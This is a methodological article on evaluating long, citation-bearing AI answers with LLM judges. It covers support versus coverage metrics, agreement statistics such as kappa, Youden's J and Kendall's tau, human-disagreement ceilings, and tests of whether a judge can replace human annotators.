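# LLM judges for long answers with citations: validity, bias and statistical power on small test sets

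## What does an LLM judge measure in a long answer with citations?

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade or compare the answers of other systems. Many of those systems look up documents and then write long answers with citations. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component finds passages relevant to a question, and a language model uses them to write an answer with citations attached to its sentences. Deep-research products such as ChatGPT Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research also plan a series of searches, read many sources and produce a report. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) contrasts such reports with single-point answers, because a report has to combine many sources into one coherent text. Either kind of output is an attributable answer if a reader can check its claims against the sources it cites.

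Long answers with citations take people a long time to read. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) paid experts to rank three reports on the same question in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, and each ranking took 45 to 50 minutes. The paper also lists 12 recent benchmarks for research reports, all of which use an LLM judge for the routine scoring.

A program can mark short factual answers without a judge by searching for an expected string, such as a date or a name. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) uses this method on two of its three question sets. For "When did the US break away from England?", the program can search for dates. The third set comes from a Reddit forum and includes questions that no single string can answer, such as how student loans affect getting a mortgage. Counting the words an answer shares with a reference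 answer helps little, because "loans make a mortgage harder to get" and "loans make a mortgage easier to get" contradict each other but differ by only one word.

A research report may have no model answer to be compared with. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes two reports on Japan's market for elderly consumers. One offers demand estimates to 2050 with a sensitivity analysis, and the other breaks down consumer segments and business opportunities. Both address the task but share little text. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviews 134 papers on text generation with evidence and counts 300 metrics. It associates exact matching with short factual questions. It finds that researchers still rely mostly on people to judge whether long text is correct, and it regards automatic scores only as indicative.

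### Truth, support, coverage and preference

A judge's score can be about four different things, and the word "quality" tends to blur them.

A claim is supported if the source it cites backs it, whether or not the claim is true. If an answer states that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a page about Berlin's nightlife, the claim is true but unsupported. A false claim can also be fully supported, for example when an answer repeats and cites a faulty web page that names Bonn as the present capital.

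Attribution means tracing generated text back to its sources. Its standard definition comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021), which set out a framework called "attributable to identified sources". A statement s is attributable to a set of source passages P if an ordinary listener would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm "According to P, s". The framework deliberately leaves out whether P is reliable, which needs a separate check. Rashkin and colleagues designed the test for trained human annotators, but it also appears in LLM judges' prompts. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with human assessors and gave the model almost the same "according to" wording as a hint.

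Coverage depends on what the question needs. An answer can have flawless citations and still leave out the main point. Gao and colleagues submitted the first two sentences of the top search result as the answer and cited that result. The citation scores were almost perfect, but the correctness score was low because two copied sentences cover so little. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives a milder example. A system was asked how long a character in the novel *The Choice* lies in a coma. It attached five citations to the words "novel" and "the choice" and none to "three months", the fact the user wanted.

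Preference is the overall verdict of a reader who has to pick one answer. It combines the other three with readability, depth and taste, and readers weigh these differently. It may also depend little on sources. Wu and colleagues let their judge, GPT-5.5, request checks of the evidence behind important claims, which a DeepSeek model carried out. The judge matched human preferences on their 80 report pairs equally often with and without the results of these checks in the scoring.

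Judges that measure coverage and judges that measure citation support can also rank systems differently. In *UNH @ Rag4Reports*, Tran, McCarthy and colleagues built several automatic judges for a 2026 contest and compared each judge's ranking of the systems with two reference rankings, one by coverage and one by citation support. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, -1 for reversed ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. A judge that checked each answer for five content points reached 0.67 against the coverage ranking and -0.05 against the citation ranking. A method that only checked citations reached 0.25 and 0.53. The exact values mean little, because the reference rankings came largely from another automatic judge and each method used its own model and prompt. Still, the gap between the coverage and citation results is too wide to ignore, and the content checklist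 gave no usable information about citations in this test.

None of the four targets covers where the answer came from. A model may write that Berlin is the capital because it learned this in training, then attach a retrieved passage that happens to agree. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. They propose a stricter standard, citation faithfulness, which requires that the source be among the retrieved documents, support the statement, and have causally influenced it. A judge that reads only the finished sentence and the passage can assess support but not causal influence, because a faithful answer and a post-rationalized one can be identical.

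Testing whether a model used the source it cites requires changing what the model reads. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, answer questions from five passages. They then copied four words of each answer into a passage the model had not cited, and asked again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about the actor. When the four words were added to the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model cited the summary instead, although the Ledger article was still available. Citations moved to the altered passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on web pages. Wallat and colleagues had found a rate of up to 57% in a much larger model, using a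 different version of the test. Neither figure applies to the deep-research systems of late 2026, but both show that a citation that supports a claim may not be the source the model used, so a citation score should not be treated as a measure of provenance.

### Checking claims against their citations

To score support, the evaluator first splits the answer into units. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses sentences (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*). In ScholarQA-CS2, the benchmark for computer-science questions that Hwang and colleagues examined, the judge lists the claims in each section. The choice of unit affects the result. If the source confirms two of the three facts in a sentence, the evaluator counts either one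 partly supported sentence or two supported claims and one unsupported claim.

Small units, however, lose their context. Rashkin and colleagues give the example "He was 25 years old", which no one can check against a source without using the surrounding dialogue to expand it to "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". A judge that receives only the original sentence has to guess who "he" is and when he was 25.

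The next step pairs each unit with the text it cites. Systems at TREC 2024 could attach up to 20 passages to a sentence, but people and the judge checked only the first, in order to cover more questions on a limited budget. A sentence therefore gets no credit if the evidence is in its second citation. ScholarQA-CS2 uses excerpts that the systems supply from their sources, and allows half credit where only a title is available. Uncited claims are harder to check because a report's conclusions often rest on facts that it cited some paragraphs earlier. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark of 50 report-writing tasks, traces these claims back through the claims they depend on to citations that could support them.

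Then the judge grades each pair. TREC uses three grades: full support, partial support (the source confirms some of the sentence but not all) and no support. A sentence without any citation counts as unsupported. In 2025 the automatic judge for this step was GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0 for the three grades, the scores are:

Citation precision = sum of the support weights ÷ number of citations checked

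Citation recall = sum of the support weights ÷ number of sentences in the answer

Suppose an answer has three sentences. The first cites a passage that fully supports it (1), the second cites a passage that partly supports it (0.5), and the third cites nothing. Precision averages support over the two cited sentences (1.5/2 = 0.75), while recall averages it over all three (1.5/3 = 0.5), so the uncited sentence lowers only recall. If every sentence had a citation, the two scores would be equal, because TREC checks just one citation per sentence.

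These numbers depend on the rule for partial support as much as on the answer. If partial support counts as zero, precision falls to 1/2 (0.5) and recall to 1/3 (about 0.33). This happens in ALCE, Gao and colleagues' benchmark, because its verdicts are yes or no. ScholarQA-CS2 counts partial support toward precision but requires full support for recall. If the uncited sentence is left out of the precision average, the same answer scores as follows.

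| Treatment of partial support | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as 0.5 (TREC) | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Counts as 0 (ALCE) | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Counts in precision only (ScholarQA-CS2) | 1.00 | 0.33 |

The answer and the verdicts are the same in every row. A precision of 0.75 in one publication and 1.00 in another may describe the same text, so we learn very little by comparing systems across benchmarks.

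Precision and recall can also rank systems differently. Superfluous citations lower precision, and uncited sentences lower recall, so a system that cites only its safest sentence can have perfect precision but poor recall. In the human ratings from *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), an early study of commercial products, Bing Chat had higher precision than NeevaAI (89.5% versus 72.0%) but lower recall (58.7% versus 67.6%).

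In 2023, ALCE automated this kind of check with an entailment model, a smaller model that decides whether one text implies another. Its lasting contribution is its treatment of sentences that no single source supports but several together do. ALCE joins all the passages a sentence cites and tests them as one text. The sentence counts toward recall if the joined text supports it. For precision, a citation counts as irrelevant if its passage alone does not support the sentence and the remaining passages still do. Suppose a sentence cites passages 2, 4 and 5, which together support it. If passage 2 does not support the sentence alone, and 4 and 5 together do, the citation to passage 2 is irrelevant. ALCE acknowledges that this rule misses passages that support part of a sentence.

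### Matching nuggets and rubric points

Measuring coverage requires a list of nuggets, the individual facts or points a good answer should contain. The method was introduced for definition questions at TREC 2003, where human assessors wrote the lists and marked the answers. In *The Great Nugget Recall*, Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o for both tasks.

In their system, GPT-4o goes through documents relevant to the question and repeatedly updates a list of at most 30 nuggets, each one to twelve words long. It then labels each nugget "vital" (a good answer must have it) or "okay" (worthwhile but not essential), and the system keeps the top 20. To score an answer, GPT-4o receives it with up to ten nuggets at a time and decides whether the answer contains each nugget fully, partly or not at all. GPT-4o matches by meaning, so an answer can contain a nugget without using any of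 its words. The verdicts are again labelled "support", "partial support" and "not support", but here they describe whether the answer contains the nugget, without checking the cited sources.

Nugget recall = nuggets that the answer contains ÷ nuggets on the list

The main TREC version is stricter. It counts only vital nuggets, in both the numerator and the denominator, and gives no credit for partial matches. For a test question about how African rulers contributed to the triangle trade, Pradeep and colleagues print five of the nuggets with GPT-4o's verdicts on one answer. GPT-4o judged that the answer fully contained two of the four vital nuggets (the rulers captured and sold slaves to Europeans; their involvement was crucial to the scale of the trade). It judged that the answer partly contained the third (they exchanged slaves for firearms) and lacked the fourth (they waged wars to capture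 more slaves). The fifth, an "okay" nugget about slavery within Africa, was a partial match. On these five, strict recall is 2/4 = 0.5 over the vital nuggets and 2/5 = 0.4 over all of them. Half credit for partial matches would raise the vital figure to 0.63.

A correct and useful point gets no credit if it is not on the nugget list, and the split between vital and okay nuggets sets the denominator of the score. NIST assessors labeled about 60% of their nuggets vital, while GPT-4o labeled 66% to 70% of its own nuggets vital for the same questions. By 2025, TREC was using several models to draft nuggets, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, and GPT-4.1 merged the drafts and marked the answers. In some of the conditions, NIST assessors edited the lists before GPT-4.1 marked the answers.

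Nugget recall also doesn't penalize padding. A forty-sentence answer scores the same as a ten-sentence answer if both contain the same ten nuggets. *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports nugget density, which is the number of covered nuggets divided by the number of sentences, and the share of sentences that contain any nugget.

Rubrics work the same way, but their items can be broader than a single fact. In ScholarQA-CS2, Claude Opus 4 assembles a list of necessary points for each question, and the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, determines what fraction of them the report covers. A separate relevance score gives the share of paragraphs that address the question. The benchmark's overall score is the unweighted average of relevance, rubric coverage, citation precision and citation recall. A two-point gain in that average could come from an eight-point gain in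 coverage, or from an eight-point gain in citation precision with no new content in the report, so readers need all four scores to tell what improved.

### Grading a whole answer and comparing two

The simplest procedure is to show a judge the question and the complete answer and ask for one grade. Tran and colleagues did this with DeepSeek v3.2, on a scale from 1 to 5 for relevance to the user's needs. The prompt contained the report but none of the cited documents, so the judge could not check whether the sources supported the claims. In their tests, the grade correlated more closely with nugget coverage than any of their other methods did, with a tau of 0.69, but its tau with citation support was only 0.27.

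A single grade also doesn't show why the judge gave it. Wu and colleagues instead grade individual reports on an average of 19 criteria per question, each with its own scale from 1 to 5 and descriptions that anchor the scale. The judge gives a grade and a rationale for each criterion, and the evaluators convert the grades to a 0–100 scale and average them. This procedure can establish whether a report meets the requirements of its task, but it is much less informative about which of two adequate reports is more useful.

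In pairwise evaluation, a judge compares two answers side by side. Hwang and colleagues explain that this method is also popular with human raters because, when there is no single correct answer, people find it easier to say which report is better than to apply a definition of quality to each. In *CompareDR*, GPT-5.5 compares two reports on guidelines specific to the question, eight on average and mostly about reasoning, synthesis and readability. For each guideline, it picks one of five verdicts from "clearly worse" to "clearly better". It judges each pair in both orders, since a verdict can depend on which text comes first. A statistical model of the Bradley–Terry type then turns the verdicts into scores by assigning each report a strength, so that the difference between two strengths predicts which report is judged better. The score reflects how well a report is expected to do against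 the other reports on the same question, so it would be higher if those reports were weaker.

Wu and colleagues had 40 reports rewritten three ways: once to improve them, once to make them worse and once to leave their quality unchanged. Human reviewers confirmed the direction of each change. The combined procedure, with separate grades and comparisons, recognized 32 of the 40 improvements. When the judge graded each report separately on the same content, it recognized 6. The gap was smaller for deteriorations, of which the combined procedure recognized 19 and separate grading 14. Separate grading was slightly better at recognizing unchanged quality. The researchers tuned the threshold for a tie on these same reports, which inflates the results for all the methods. Even so, separate grades on a five-point scale seem poorly suited to detecting small improvements, which developers usually want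 to detect.

Comparison, by contrast, does not show whether a report is good enough, since a report can beat a poor rival and still fail the task. It can also hide trade-offs. In *CompareDR*, ChatGPT Deep Research and LongCat-DeepResearch, a system from the Chinese company Meituan, had similar totals of 83.08 and 82.62 points out of 100. LongCat was ahead by 7.81 points on reasoning and behind by 5.74 on readability, so a reader who cares more about one of these would clearly prefer one system, which the totals do not show.

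### Systematic and random error

Whatever the procedure, a judge's score differs from the verdict that careful human assessors would reach. It helps to write the score as a sum:

judge's score = human verdict + systematic error + random error

Random error varies from one measurement to the next without consistently pushing scores up or down. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, and the judge can grade the same answer differently. The choice of test questions also adds random error, because another sample would have favored one system or the other a little more. Averaging over more questions reduces the error from all three sources. If the gap between two systems varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.30, the average gap has a standard error of 0.06 over 25 questions and 0.03 over 100.

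Systematic error shifts scores in the same direction each time, so adding questions makes the average more precise without removing the error. When Pradeep and colleagues compared judgments of the same nuggets and answers, human assessors chose "support" in 35.6% of cases and "partial support" in 6.6%, while GPT-4o chose them in 27.2% and 18.7%. GPT-4o had labeled many of the full matches as partial, possibly because of how its prompt was worded. Strict nugget recall doesn't count partial matches, so the automatic scores were about eight points too low on average.

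Such an error does little harm to a comparison as long as it is the same size for both systems. If two systems cover equally many nuggets and the judge marks both down by eight points, the difference between their scores is still zero. But if it marks the first down by eight points and the second by only three, the second appears five points better though it covers no more nuggets. Perhaps the second states its facts in the short, plain form that the nuggets have. This is differential error, a judge error whose rate differs between the systems being compared. A larger test set makes the false gap look more certain, and averaging ten replies from the judge does not help if it misreads the same sentences each time. Dietz and colleagues consider LLM-based evaluation particularly prone to systematic distortion, especially when builders adopt parts of the evaluation in their own systems.

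A reported improvement in a judge's score is therefore open to doubt on grounds of validity, bias and statistical power. The score is valid if it follows what people mean by support, coverage or a better answer. The judge is biased if its errors favor one of the systems. Statistical power is the probability that a test with this many questions would detect a real difference of the size in question. Adding questions improves only the power, while checking validity and bias requires comparing the judge with human labels.

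## How is a judge checked against human judgement?

Checking a judge requires a calibration set, a sample of answers that have both a human label and a judge score. The label and the score must assess the same thing. If people rate whole reports while the judge checks single citations, no statistic can measure how often they agree.

### Agreement on single verdicts

Suppose people and a judge each decide whether 200 cited sentences have the support of their sources, and people pass exactly half of them.

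| | People pass | People fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 90 | 20 | 110 |
| Judge fails | 10 | 80 | 90 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Raw agreement is the share of sentences on which the judge and the human give the same verdict. Sensitivity is the share of human passes that the judge also passes, and specificity is the share of human fails that it also fails. Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one.

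Raw agreement = (90 + 80) ÷ 200 = 0.85

Sensitivity = 90 ÷ 100 = 0.90

Specificity = 80 ÷ 100 = 0.80

Youden's J = 0.90 + 0.80 − 1 = 0.70

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. People pass 50% of the sentences and the judge passes 55%. If both kept these rates but gave verdicts at random, they would both pass 27.5% of the sentences (0.50 × 0.55) and both fail 22.5% (0.50 × 0.45), so they would agree on half the sentences.

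Cohen's kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.70

Kappa equals J here only because people pass exactly half the sentences. The next table shows the same judge with different shares of good sentences.

| Share that people pass | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
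| 50% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.39 |

As the share rises from 50% to 95%, raw agreement goes up and kappa falls by almost half, although the judge is no better or worse. Raw agreement is more misleading than kappa because, in the last row, a judge that passed every sentence without reading it would have a raw agreement of 0.95. That is higher than the useful judge's score, even though the specificity, J and kappa of the judge that passed everything would all be zero.

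Kappa is also uninformative when one rater gives every item the same verdict, because chance agreement then equals raw agreement and kappa is zero whatever the other rater does. This happened in one of three experiments testing *ragR* (2026), a software package for building and scoring RAG systems, when a human annotator judged every statement supported. Across the experiments, the package's automatic judge agreed with the annotators on support 90.1% to 93.1% of the time. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, ranged from 0.885 to 0.926. AC1 does not drop to zero when nearly all items pass, but it can also be high for a judge that detects no errors. The judge in the last row of the table passes everything and would have an AC1 of about 0.95.

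Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for choosing judges by J because of what it does to a comparison. If a judge's error rates are the same on both systems, then:

Measured gap = J × true gap

A true ten-point gain in supported sentences would therefore appear as seven points under a judge with a J of 0.70. Collot and colleagues describe two unnamed judges that checked 1,000 responses for rule violations, of which 83 contained one. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the acceptable responses, for a J of 0.61. Judge B caught 57% and cleared 92%, for a J of 0.49. B nevertheless has higher raw agreement (0.90 against 0.85) and higher kappa (0.42 against 0.38, calculated from the published counts). B scores higher on these two measures mainly because most of the responses were acceptable, but A would show more of a real difference between two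 systems.

A judge's sensitivity and specificity depend on how hard the items are, though not on the share of good answers. A judge that catches invented facts may miss a claim that goes slightly beyond its cited source. If newer systems make subtler mistakes, a calibration set built from older systems' answers will overstate the judge's specificity on the newer ones.

Collot and colleagues also reject kappa because it measures consistency between raters, when the aim is accuracy against the truth. This argument holds when the human label is the truth, but a reader's view of which report is better is closer to one opinion among several. It seems best to publish the full two-by-two table so that readers can calculate all five numbers.

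For graded scores, many studies report a correlation, which stays the same if a judge scores every answer too low by the same amount. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hypothetical judge that scores every answer 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1. Its correlation with people could be 0.95 while its kappa is only 0.45. Of the 54 real judges tested on RAG answers, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the human consensus, but only 27 of these also agreed with individual annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

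### Agreement on the ranking of systems

Developers often care more about which system is better than about single verdicts. The usual way to check a judge's ranking of systems against the human ranking is Kendall's tau, which compares the two pair by pair. At TREC 2025, Upadhyay and colleagues use kappa for single relevance labels and tau for the ranking of systems.

Kendall's tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) ÷ all pairs

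Five systems form ten pairs. If people and the judge order nine pairs the same way and one the opposite way, tau is (9 − 1) ÷ 10 = 0.8. Without ties, the share of reversed pairs is (1 − tau) ÷ 2, so a tau of 0.5 means the judge reverses one pair in four.

A judge can rank systems well even if it is often wrong about single answers, because averaging over questions removes much of its random error. Suppose one system is ten points better than another on every question, and the judge's error on each answer is random with a standard deviation of 25 points. The judge will score the better system higher about 61% of the time on a single question, and about 98% of the time on the average of 50 questions.

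Pradeep and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed with people more closely on the overall ranking of systems at TREC 2024 than on rankings for each question or scores for individual answers. They compared scores for which GPT-4o both wrote the nuggets and marked the answers with scores for which people did both. The tau between the two overall rankings was 0.73 when only vital nuggets counted and 0.76 when all of them did. When they ranked the systems separately on each question, the average tau was between 0.36 and 0.54. When they treated every answer as a separate observation, it was between 0.30 and 0.44. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024), an earlier analysis of the same contest, found a tau of 0.52 per question and 0.32 over all answers.

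GPT-4o's scores thus ranked systems fairly well overall but were a poor guide to which answer was better on a given question. A developer who reads individual low-scoring answers to find out what went wrong is relying on the weaker, question-level agreement. A high tau also does not rule out differential error.

### Weak systems and the tau of 0.51

Tau also depends on which systems are compared. In a set of ten systems, six might be clearly bad at different levels and four good and close together. A judge that ranks the six bad systems correctly below the other four, but orders those four at random, will get about three of the 45 pairs wrong, for a tau of (42 − 3) ÷ 45 = 0.87, even though its expected tau among the top four is zero.

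The best-known figure for this effect is a tau of 0.51 among the top 20 systems. It comes from *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024), which reanalyzed 75 systems from TREC 2024 that each returned a ranked list of passages. An automatic judge called UMBRELA had graded how relevant the passages were, and nobody had written or scored a long answer. *DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) quotes the figure while discussing how to evaluate long reports with citations, so a reader could easily mistake it for a result about such reports.

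Over all 75 systems, tau between the UMBRELA and human rankings was 0.89. It was about 0.85 for the top 60 systems, 0.51 for the top 20 and 0.56 for the top 15. Among the top 20, the two rankings disagreed on the order of 24% of pairs. UMBRELA's top system came fifth in the human ranking, and the top system in the human ranking came sixth in UMBRELA's.

Some of these swaps may be noise in the human ranking. People had judged only 27 questions, and Clarke and Dietz point out that the comparison has no error bars. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) argues that no automatic score can perfectly match noisy human labels, and that repeating the same human study could give a different correlation. This noise matters most when two systems have similar scores, because a few changed labels can reverse their order.

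The size of the drop also varies. *DoGMaTiQ* generates nuggets automatically, and its system rankings had a tau of 0.734 with rankings based on human-written nuggets. The correlations stayed nearly the same when Li and colleagues compared only a subset of high-priority systems. Their tau against fully manual judgments was 0.505. This is close to Clarke and Dietz's 0.51, but the two figures measure different things, since the 0.505 is for agreement on reports over the full set of systems.

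Researchers in machine translation and summarization found this problem before LLM judges existed. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) reports that removing outlying systems lowered the correlation between human ratings and BLEU, a score based on shared word sequences, from 0.85 to 0.58 for English–Kazakh translation. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) reports that the correlation between human judgements and ROUGE, another word-overlap score, was near zero for pairs of summarization systems whose scores differed by the small amounts researchers usually report.

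A tau over all systems is therefore weak evidence that the judge can detect a small improvement to a good system. A study should also report tau for the top systems, and preferably the share of system pairs that the judge orders correctly when the gap between them is about as large as the improvement being tested.

### The ceiling set by human disagreement

A judge's agreement with humans should be compared with how well the humans agree with each other, since no judge can agree perfectly with people who disagree. Han and colleagues had three experts score each of 1,994 RAG answers against a reference answer. The average kappa between two experts was 0.801, and GPT-4.1's average kappa with the experts was 0.792, so it agreed with them almost as well as another expert would have. Comparing an answer with a reference is a fairly well-defined task, and agreement between experts may be much lower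 for open-ended reports.

For ratings on a scale, reliability gives the ceiling. If R₁ is the correlation between the ratings of two individual raters, the reliability of the average of k raters is:

Rₖ = k × R₁ ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × R₁)

The highest expected correlation between a judge's scores and the average of k experts' scores is the square root of Rₖ, the reliability of that average. In SummEval, a set of 1,600 machine-written news summaries, the correlation between individual experts' coherence scores is 0.559. The average of three experts' scores has a reliability of 0.79, so the highest expected correlation for a judge is 0.89.

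This calculation comes from *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026), a November workshop paper that also shows a limitation of such a ceiling. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated every SummEval summary on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Narayanan had one judge, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, rate the same summaries and compared its ratings with each panel's. Depending on the dimension, its correlation was between 0.43 and 0.61 with the experts and between 0.03 and 0.07 with the crowdworkers.

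Carelessness among the crowdworkers doesn't explain the gap, because they agreed well with each other. The correlation between one crowdworker and the average of the other four was between 0.61 and 0.63. A weak judge doesn't explain it either, because the experts' average predicted the crowd ratings no better than the judge did. Smaller models from the same family, down to 0.5 billion parameters, agreed with the experts much less than the judge did, and agreed with the crowd about as little as it did.

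The two panels seem to have rated different things. Which of 16 systems had written the summary explained 18% to 34% of the variance in the experts' scores, but only about 1% in the crowdworkers' scores, no more than chance would produce. The crowdworkers' scores varied mainly with the news article. A developer who checked a judge against the crowdworkers would have had reliable labels with no information about which system was better.

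Narayanan tested one dataset, one model family and one prompt, on summaries without citations. The panels also followed different procedures, so the cause of the gap is unclear. Still, an agreement figure means little unless the study states who the raters were and how they worked. Agreement between two LLM judges is no substitute for agreement with human raters, since both judges can differ from people in the same way.

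### Testing whether a judge can replace a person

None of these statistics has a natural pass mark. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose that a judge should pass if it represents the group of human annotators about as well as a member of that group does. The test needs at least three people who label the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them.

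1. Set one annotator aside.
2. For each item, calculate how well the judge's label matches the labels of the remaining annotators, and do the same for the annotator set aside. With categories such as "supported" and "unsupported", the match is the share of remaining annotators who chose the same label.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the judge matches at least as well as the annotator, and the share on which the annotator matches at least as well as the judge. Ties count toward both.
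4. Subtract a margin from the annotator's share, because human labels cost more. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. A paired t-test then determines whether the judge's share is significantly above the reduced figure.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for the number of tests.
6. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

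Suppose that, on 100 answers, the judge matches the other annotators better than an expert does in 15 cases, the expert does better in 20, and they tie in 65. Counting ties for both, the judge scores 0.80 and the expert 0.85. With the expert margin of 0.2, the judge has to beat 0.65, and its score is significantly higher (t = −2.5, p < 0.01). With the crowdworker margin of 0.1, it has to beat 0.75, and the difference is not significant (t = −0.8). Because the margin can decide the result, researchers should fix it before they see the labels.

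Calderon and colleagues tried six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. On MT-Bench, where experts compare two chatbot conversations, GPT-4o agreed with the majority 68% of the time but beat none of the three experts. On SummEval, no model passed until the prompt included four examples with human scores.

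The requirement that the same people label every item is hard to meet for research reports. Hwang and colleagues measured 45 to 50 minutes per ranking, so 50 rankings would take each expert about 40 hours. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026), whose team includes the earlier test's three authors, removes this requirement. Each item still needs at least three human labels, but different people can label different items.

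The AltRA-Test measures how agreement changes when the judge replaces one person. A program draws a random sample of the items, with repeats allowed, and picks three human labels for each. It then makes a copy in which the judge's label replaces one of the three. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement among several raters, for both versions, and repeats the procedure several hundred times. The judge passes if it increases disagreement (1 minus alpha) by at most a tenth in at least about 95% of the repetitions. For example, if alpha among people is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and may rise by 0.04, so the mixed panel's alpha has to stay above 0.56.

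Omar and colleagues recommend at least 100 items, based mainly on simulations with known correct labels. The test accepted 88% of the simulated judges that were more accurate than the simulated people with 100 items, and 98% with 200. It accepted fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. They also ran 18 models on 20 real datasets. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset with a standard prompt, and in 95 when each used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most successful, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets. On one dataset where people agreed strongly, with an alpha of 0.90, no judge passed, and the best one lowered alpha to 0.61.

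The margin grows with human disagreement, so a judge that answers at random can pass if people barely agree. Omar and colleagues therefore advise using the test only where alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets on preferences between generated outputs were below that level, and comparisons of whole reports may have the same problem.

Neither test can detect mistakes that the judge shares with the annotators. Both tests also pool the answers of all systems, so a judge can pass and still produce a false improvement if its few errors favor one system.

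### Independent labels and endorsed verdicts

All of these methods assume that people gave their labels without seeing the judge's. Some studies instead show people the judge's verdict and ask whether they accept it. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this for DualGraph, a system that writes research reports. The study used ten cases from a benchmark, five with reports by DualGraph and five with reports by OpenAI Deep Research, with 254 grading criteria in total. For each criterion, five annotators saw the report, a reference report, and the LLM judge's score and reasoning. They marked the score and reasoning as "reasonable" or "unreasonable".

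The annotators endorsed 1,238 of 1,270 verdicts (97.5%), and all five endorsed the verdict on 225 of the 254 criteria. This is much weaker evidence that the judge is reliable than 97.5% agreement between independent scores would be, though Shi and colleagues call it strong. A reader may find a 7 out of 10 reasonable after reading an argument for it, and would perhaps have found a 5 or an 8 just as reasonable. Without independent human scores, nobody can construct the two-by-two table needed to calculate the judge's sensitivity or specificity.

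The study also reports an AC1 of 0.95, but this measures agreement among the annotators, and AC1 is high whenever almost every answer is "reasonable". The 29 criteria without unanimous endorsement received only 32 "unreasonable" marks in total, so at least 26 of them had a single objector. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, is between 0.02 and 0.07 on these counts. Kappa is always unstable when nearly all verdicts are the same, but here the annotators hardly ever objected to the same criterion. Either the judge made almost no clear mistakes or the annotators rarely noticed them, and the study's design cannot show which.

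SummEval suggests how much seeing other raters' scores can affect agreement. Its experts rated the summaries twice, the second time with their colleagues' first scores in view, and their Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71. Some of that increase may come from experts correcting oversights, but the second-round labels were no longer independent.

Asking annotators whether they endorse a judge's verdict is quicker than having them score a report from scratch, and it can reveal faulty reasoning that a score alone would hide. Researchers could make this check more informative by mixing in some deliberately wrong verdicts and counting how many the annotators reject. If annotators also endorse most of the wrong verdicts, an endorsement rate of 97.5% is weak evidence that the judge is accurate.

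## Do judges agree with people on whether a source supports a claim?

In published studies, agreement between people and LLM judges on citation support ranges from 56% to more than 90%. GPT-4o had the lowest agreement and the smaller GPT-4o-mini had one of the highest, so the strength of the judge does not explain the range. Differences in the texts people read, the grades they could choose and how well the people agreed with each other probably matter more.

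### The TREC 2024 support study

Thakur and colleagues collected by far the most human labels. They compared GPT-4o with NIST assessors on 45 submissions to TREC 2024, using 36 questions from Bing's search logs. For each sentence with a citation, both graded how well the first cited passage supported it, using TREC's three-grade scale. The passages were typically 500 to 1,000 characters long. On 22 questions, the assessors labeled 6,742 sentence-passage pairs from scratch. On the other 14, they saw GPT-4o's label first and could change it, which produced another 4,165 labels.

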